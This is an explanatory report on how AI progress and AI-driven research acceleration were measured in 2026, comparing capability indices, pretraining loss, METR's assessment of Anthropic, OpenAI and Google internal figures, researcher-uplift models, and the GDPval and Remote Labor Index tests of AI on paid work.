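Todd also repeats a claim that Anthropic anchored its scale wrongly by assigning 130 to the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. In scores that Anthropic published in December, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the updated version is 3 points higher. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the error would have stretched a 17-point gap to 20 points and inflated every rate on the chart by about 18%. It could not have created an acceleration, because it would have multiplied the rates before and after the break by the same factor.

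Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased its training computation by more than it could repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would keep making progress faster.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they had sped up AI development itself.

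Todd found the first two most plausible. They predict that later models would return to the old slope, while the others predict that the faster pace would continue.

### What later models did to the estimate

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is only weak evidence that the jump was temporary, because Opus 4.7 was probably a much smaller model.

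The industry's best scores are a better test of whether progress accelerated a second time. Epoch AI gives 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June and in the same class as Mythos. If scores had risen from GPT-5's level at 16.6 points a year, Epoch's trend for reasoning models, they would have reached 161.8 and 163.9 on those dates. Both scores fall below that trend, so there was no second acceleration at the industry's frontier by June.

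The best score has since reached 173, a rise of at least 21 points a year since Fable 5. But Epoch has refitted the index in that time, and Fable 5's confidence interval, from 159 to 166, is wide enough to be consistent with the old rate.

Anthropic's own models kept up a faster pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's index with unreleased models added, and its chart shows a trend of about 29 points a year, almost exactly Anthropic's April estimate with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The faster rate of 67 points a year, estimated with the later breakpoint, did not last.

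Even with more models, the shape of the change is open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without trend lines, with public models only and with only the largest models of each period. METR had argued that a one-off jump was not the whole explanation, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well.

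In November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist split the frontier by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when the slope of their scores also roughly doubled. Two companies therefore each sped up once and then led the index, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

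Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with programming, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Nostalgebraist asks why both shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which would have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. This is a reasonable challenge, since one explanation would cover both accelerations. But similar accelerations in sparse data can have different causes, and test scores alone can't identify them.

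### Acceleration measured by pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a different measure, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. In Pachocki's view, most of the techniques used to build AI models only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining, so tracking that process should give the best view of progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on this measure.

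Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, reverses the sign, and averages over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*.

OpenAI calls *L* log-perplexity. A model that was always certain of the right token would score 0, and *e*⁻ᴸ is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

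OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The contrast with the index is clearest in the models OpenAI released during the flat stretch. The index scores in the following figures from oaoage are on Anthropic's version of the scale.

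| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The most striking mismatch between the two measures is that GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text, yet scored 12 points lower on the index. Measured by the index, progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a fairly steady pace, while measured by OpenAI's loss, it nearly stopped after GPT-4 and sped up sharply in 2026.

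Raschka and Mowshowitz also disagreed about OpenAI's chart, though each is right about a different part of the curve. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4 in almost three years, so OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

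The sevenfold figure is not good evidence of a lasting change of speed. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI was widely known to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the steep part of the curve includes progress that might otherwise have come earlier, and neither slope is a good guide to the future. The choice of slope matters because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate and roughly three years at the earlier one.

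The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a total loss of 900 is 0.9 per token if the text is split into 1,000 tokens, but 1.0 per token if it is split into 900. Mowshowitz says the chart may not correct for this, but doubts that Ord is right about the overall shape.

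### What the index and the loss leave out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

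Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much improvement does not show up in a model's loss. The study used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its loss before reasoning training. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would not have appeared in their losses. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and got similar results on code and on ordinary web text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve. It is uncertain whether the same share applies to the leading closed models.

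Loss is also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. A company could also easily worsen its score on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, though it might be extremely capable. Loss also has a lower limit, since no model can predict every word a person will write. Nobody knows where that limit is, so a slowing curve could mean that the models are close to it.

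The index includes the effects of every stage of training, but only on the skills its benchmarks test. It can also miss a better base model that a company has not yet learned to use well.

The two measures diverged again in 2026, but this time loss improved faster. METR suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Many benchmarks let a model work through a problem before answering, but loss is measured without that step. If the newest models benefit less from extra writing than earlier ones did, their index scores will rise less than expected from their losses. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

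Anthropic plans to track several things at once: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

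## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google measure their own research speed

Benchmarks and indices describe finished AI models. In autumn 2026, figures also came out on the work inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on whether AI now helps them build better models faster. If it does, those models could speed up research again, a loop the industry calls recursive self-improvement.

The three accounts seem to contradict each other because they use different measures. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, but the two companies measured their progress on different indices. OpenAI reported a success rate on tasks, not a rate of progress. It said that its coding agents, AI models that carry out long programming jobs by themselves, completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four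 hours.

### Anthropic's faster climb

METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

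On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the company's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

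The result also varies with the analysis. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were handled, and that it fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were included. That drop fits Todd's suspicion, raised in the spring about Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. But they may provide less independent information than their number suggests, because two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models.

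METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning. METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a credible commercial reason, but it leaves the public with the index, which can show that the pace changed but not why.

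### A threshold at two

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

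Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

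METR was right about the wording, because a measurement with an interval of 1.3 to 3 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out nearly everything Anthropic knew. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

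If the pace rose from 15 points a year to 29 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads the requirement about causes.

Reactions also depended on what people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz had expected one, and was surprised mainly that so many others were surprised.

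### OpenAI's count of delegated work

The earlier of OpenAI's two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), mostly measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

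A single agent per researcher, running around the clock, would produce the last figure, a ratio of 3, because a day has three eight-hour shifts. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the workforce has tripled. Running time also includes hours an agent spends on a bad idea.

Some of OpenAI's other indicators relate more closely to research. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers asked fewer questions in an internal channel for getting technical help from other teams, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

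OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, covers inputs, working methods and outputs, including lines of code and OpenAI's own capability index. Its best-known result is a 46% success rate without human help on tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% is an average across kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

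A rise from 23% to 46% doubles the success rate but cuts the failure rate by less than a third, from 77% to 54%. On a curve like METR's, with the slope that fits GPT-5, the same rise corresponds to a time horizon almost four times as long. If the rise took about seven months, the horizon doubled every three to four months, about as fast as METR's recent trend.

That conversion assumes the tasks stayed similar, but they probably didn't. Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI found in September that they were handing over longer and higher-level work as the agents improved. This would make the success rate understate progress. Other features of the data could make the agents look better than they are. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, OpenAI dropped the uncertain cases, and task length was an estimate of how long a person would need.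 Even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, over half involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI warned against reading its figures as a rate of progress. As agents take over the easy parts of research, the parts they cannot do take up more of the researchers' effort and slow down the rest.

### Google's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October figures, which Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), showed that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

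The 88% is nearly useless as a measure of speed, although it has attracted attention because it seems to show how far Google is from automation. A person counts as contributing to a change whether they type one correction or rewrite half the code. Suppose the other 12% of changes now take no human time. If each of the 88% takes a programmer as long as before, the same staff can make 1.14 times as many changes. If each takes a tenth as long, they can make 11 times as many.

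The steady index is better evidence because it measures the pace of improvement directly, but it doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. Many researchers believe that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If so, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its pace, and AI may have been supplying some of that effort. Google's leaders have also given more than one account. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

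### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, writing in a personal capacity and noting that others at METR disagree, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies how much one researcher gets done in a given time.

Kwa treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, output is

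*Y* = *q*ᵝ *r*¹⁻ᵝ,

where *q* is the amount of code, *r* the amount of everything else, and *β* the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor *M* and the rest stays the same, research output rises by *M*ᵝ. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked. The uplift is then 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83.

More code may be of little use without more of the other inputs to research. Kwa tested this by varying how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If they replace each other poorly, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must produce far more for total code to grow eightfold. In one such case, researchers spend only 17% of their time coding, they code 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two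 replace each other easily, researchers will have shifted their time towards coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. With 95% of their time spent coding at 4.2 times the old speed, the uplift is 3.07. In the extreme case, where code adds nothing beyond a fixed ratio to other work, code could only have doubled.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that overall research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power is unchanged, a 2.83-fold uplift in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. The same facts can therefore support "eight times", "nearly three times" and "not quite double". They are also consistent with Anthropic's April statement about research as a whole, which said that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

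The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. Kwa gives reasons to doubt this, including that AI may use more lines for the same work. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, but Kwa calls this guess sketchy. The table below applies both of Kwa's formulas to the raw and corrected figures for three values of *β*.

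| Share of time once spent coding | Uplift, all lines counted | Research as a whole | Uplift, corrected for longer code | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The share of time matters more than anything Kwa tested. Kwa held it at one half throughout but said a fuller analysis should vary it.

Some evidence suggests that a large correction for length isn't needed. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Kwa thinks the newer models are unlikely to be that much wordier.

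A second problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching agents and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI might speed up such work more than twentyfold, but the code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Kwa built a version of the model in which AI helps much less with important code than with trivial code. For plausible mixtures of the two, the uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the correction for length reduced it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

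Another assumption of the model is that researchers spend their time where it helps the research most, but they may be writing code because it has become fun. People are poor judges of what helps their work. In the same METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa thinks that the programmers' inexperience with AI partly explains the result, and that this explanation would not apply at Anthropic.

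Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. That is reasonable given the limited data, but the whole estimate depends on a count of lines of code, and only Anthropic could say what the code was for.

### Cotra's tenfold researchers

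Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the pace of model improvement to how much AI has sped up the researchers. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of improvement, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods for using it. AI has sped up only the second, so all the acceleration must come from better methods. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If computing power had contributed half as much as methods, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3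 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Next, discovering better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to grow by the square of the factor, which gives 4 to 9. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the required uplift would be about 10, with wide uncertainty. That would be like each researcher having ten days to work for every calendar day, which is worth far more than having ten times the staff.

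Cotra's squaring step greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table below applies the first two steps to several estimates from METR's assessment, assuming that computing power contributes between half as much as better methods and the same amount. It attributes all of the acceleration to AI and omits the final step.

| Pace of model improvement | Required pace of better methods | Required labour uplift |
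|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (bottom of the interval) | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times (other developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 3 times (top of the interval) | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

METR's interval is therefore consistent with an uplift of 2 to 25 times. Cotra's method agrees with Kwa's figure of 2.8 at 1.4 times, but gives at least double that figure at 1.9 times, even without the last step.

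For models to improve twice as fast, Kwa requires an uplift of 3.5 and Cotra about 10. The gap comes from Cotra's other two steps, in which training computation grows no faster than before and easy ideas run out, since the two hardly differ on how labour turns into research. By Cotra's first two steps, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 would make models improve only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Either the uplift at Anthropic was well above 2.8 by autumn, which is possible given how steeply its code output was rising, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

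Cotra finds support, though weak, in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. In spring, they had reported a median of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay called this very unlikely and offered a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x.

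The wording of a survey question can also change the answer by a factor of two. In METR (2026), the median engineer or researcher reported working three times as fast with AI. When the same people were asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, and gave tentative reasons to think that even the value figures were too high.

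If Cotra is right about the uplift, faster researchers build better models, which make researchers faster still. By Cotra's naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether delegation speeds up progress

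Narayanan distinguishes the tasks people can delegate to AI from the speed at which a field advances, a distinction missing from this argument. A ten-week project might include five weeks of coding, two of deciding what to try and three of waiting for experiments. If agents did all the coding instantly, the project would still take five weeks. Counting delegated work would show half the project automated, but the team would finish at most twice as many projects in the same time. The gain may be smaller if the team used to do the coding while it waited for experiments.

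Kwa's model contains a partial answer. A strict bottleneck of that kind would have kept code output from more than doubling, because nobody would have had a use for the rest, yet Anthropic's output rose eightfold. This argument holds only if people write code because research needs it. If much of the new code is barely useful, the eightfold rise is compatible with Narayanan's view and would resemble the pattern he describes in software companies.

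METR's index result is the better reply because it measures how fast models improve rather than how much work agents do. But it covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that nobody knows how far it applies to more complicated work.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in everyday work at each company, and compared it with the length one would expect from benchmarks.

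| Benchmark-based figure | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of the same model, converted to a METR horizon | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project | 111 | 114 |
| Best index score on 1 September, converted to a METR horizon | 133 | 177 |

The last row represents 26.7 hours, so the horizons in company work must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are based on the wrong charts, but he does not blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they built their models.

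An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours if success falls very gradually as tasks get longer. A curve of the type METR uses that passes through both points has a 50% horizon of about two hours. METR's best figure for public models in November, also at 50%, was 27 hours, or about 13 times as long. The gap between benchmarks and work is large at either success rate but much larger at 80%, so much of Naam's finding is about reliability. The jump from 23% to 46% suggests that horizons near the 50% mark have been growing quickly.

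One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison, and this is a strong objection to the bottom row. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon inferred from index scores, while METR measured a 50% horizon of about the same length. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's was less than a tenth. At similar proportions, METR's 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of between two and a half and five hours, which is 12 to 25 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. The conversion from index to hours seems to account for much of the largest ratios, but a gap of 12 to 25 times is still far too wide to dismiss.

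Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Naam says Anthropic has not released data good enough to find out, and calls its redaction of METR's evidence irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the bottom row of the table, which uses the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's work with the benchmark results of the same model.

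The remaining objection is that benchmark designers try to remove tasks nobody could complete, while people at work sometimes ask for things that turn out to be ill-defined or unachievable. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the feasible ones. With the slope that fits GPT-5, this alone would cut the measured 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its true length, and bring a ratio of 33 down to about 6. The 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

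Nobody has published the share of impossible requests at either company, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would also do little to explain why the gap widened between June and October, unless that share grew because researchers responded to better agents by asking for more that could not be done. A manager deciding what to hand over to agents would still want the uncorrected number, since vague and impossible requests are part of the job, but a forecaster estimating how fast the models themselves are improving would need a count of those requests to correct it.

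## Tests of AI on paid work

Two tests of AI on ordinary paid work, published in autumn 2025, gave results that seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI announced the first, GDPval, on 25 September in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In October the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the second, the Remote Labor Index, on which the best AI agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

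Commentators reached opposite verdicts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were approaching the level of professionals on many tasks. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, reported that AI agents failed 97% of the time on real remote work. GPT-5 scored about 39% on the test Axios covered and 1.7% on the other, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

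### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. These are the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay within the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

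Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project came with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. An AI agent had to complete each project in full.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
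|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| What the AI receives | Full instructions and reference files | The brief and input files |
| Grading | Blind comparison by experts, over an hour each | Comparison with the professional's work by three evaluators, about 11 minutes each |
| To pass, the work must be | As good as the expert's or better | As good at meeting the brief as the professional's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
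| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

### Where the gap comes from

The freelance projects take people about twice as long, but length explains little of the gap. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

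The pass rule doesn't explain the gap either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The rest called the work acceptable but weaker than the human version, or better than it. Counting usable work as a pass, which is closer to the question a client would ask, would raise GPT-5's score from 39% to about 82% and widen the gap.

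Noise in the grading accounts for a few points. Pairs of GDPval experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time, and random errors in a two-way comparison pull every score towards 50%. If errors were equally likely in both directions, that much disagreement would turn a true score of 33% into 39%. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

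Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, with some video and design. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate professional software and then look at or listen to the result. Agents submitted eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses whose appearance changed between views. They did well on projects resembling office tasks, such as writing reports and coding interactive charts, and on some audio and image work.

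The choice of projects probably also lowered AI's score. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page, and coding is one of the things AI does best. No one has run the office tasks and the freelance projects under identical rules, so it is not known exactly how much each difference between the two tests contributes to the gap in scores.

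Both tests leave out an important part of most jobs, which is finding out what needs doing. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

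Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet none of the six models that Hong tried a month later met the standard for an employee. A job can be two-thirds right and still be unusable until a person finishes it, so an average score and a count of acceptable jobs can give very different impressions of the same work.

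### A year of rising scores

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen much faster than the first results suggested. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest score, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, from comparisons that Anthropic published in November.

| Date | Leading model or agent | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
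| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The October result could not have shown much about how fast AI was progressing. Manus led two rivals by a single project, and a rise from six projects to ten could easily be due to chance. Scores were near the bottom of the index, where it could hardly separate models, just as a saturated benchmark can't separate models near the top. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated this and also asked evaluators which of two agents came closer to finishing each project. By that measure, newer models were already doing steadily better.

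GDPval scores rose first. By spring 2026 the best was roughly 74% wins or ties, up 26 percentage points in about half a year. Remote Labor Index scores rose by less than two points in that time, then increased sharply. A steady rise in general ability would produce this order, as with the easy and hard benchmarks used earlier to explain Epoch's index.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months over the whole year. Measured by failures, the same change was a drop of two-fifths, from 97.5% of projects to 58.7%. GDPval's share of lost comparisons halved in about half that time. Observers who count successes will therefore see faster progress on the Remote Labor Index, while those who count failures may see it on GDPval. The three-month doubling cannot last beyond about March 2027, because the score would by then pass 100%.

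Recent progress on GDPval is harder to follow. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for that model in October. The public leaderboard also has two main figures, wins alone and wins plus ties, and Epoch AI shows wins alone by default. Comparing a recent wins-only rate with the original 47.6%, which included ties, understates the improvement.

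Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it, so the AI was not necessarily very cheap. It is reasonable to test models under conditions that bring results closer to the best they can do, but the 2.5% and the 15.8% come from different experiments.

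Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a July figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of 240 projects. Counting the remaining 22 as failures would have given 14.6%, so the missing projects made little difference to the trend.

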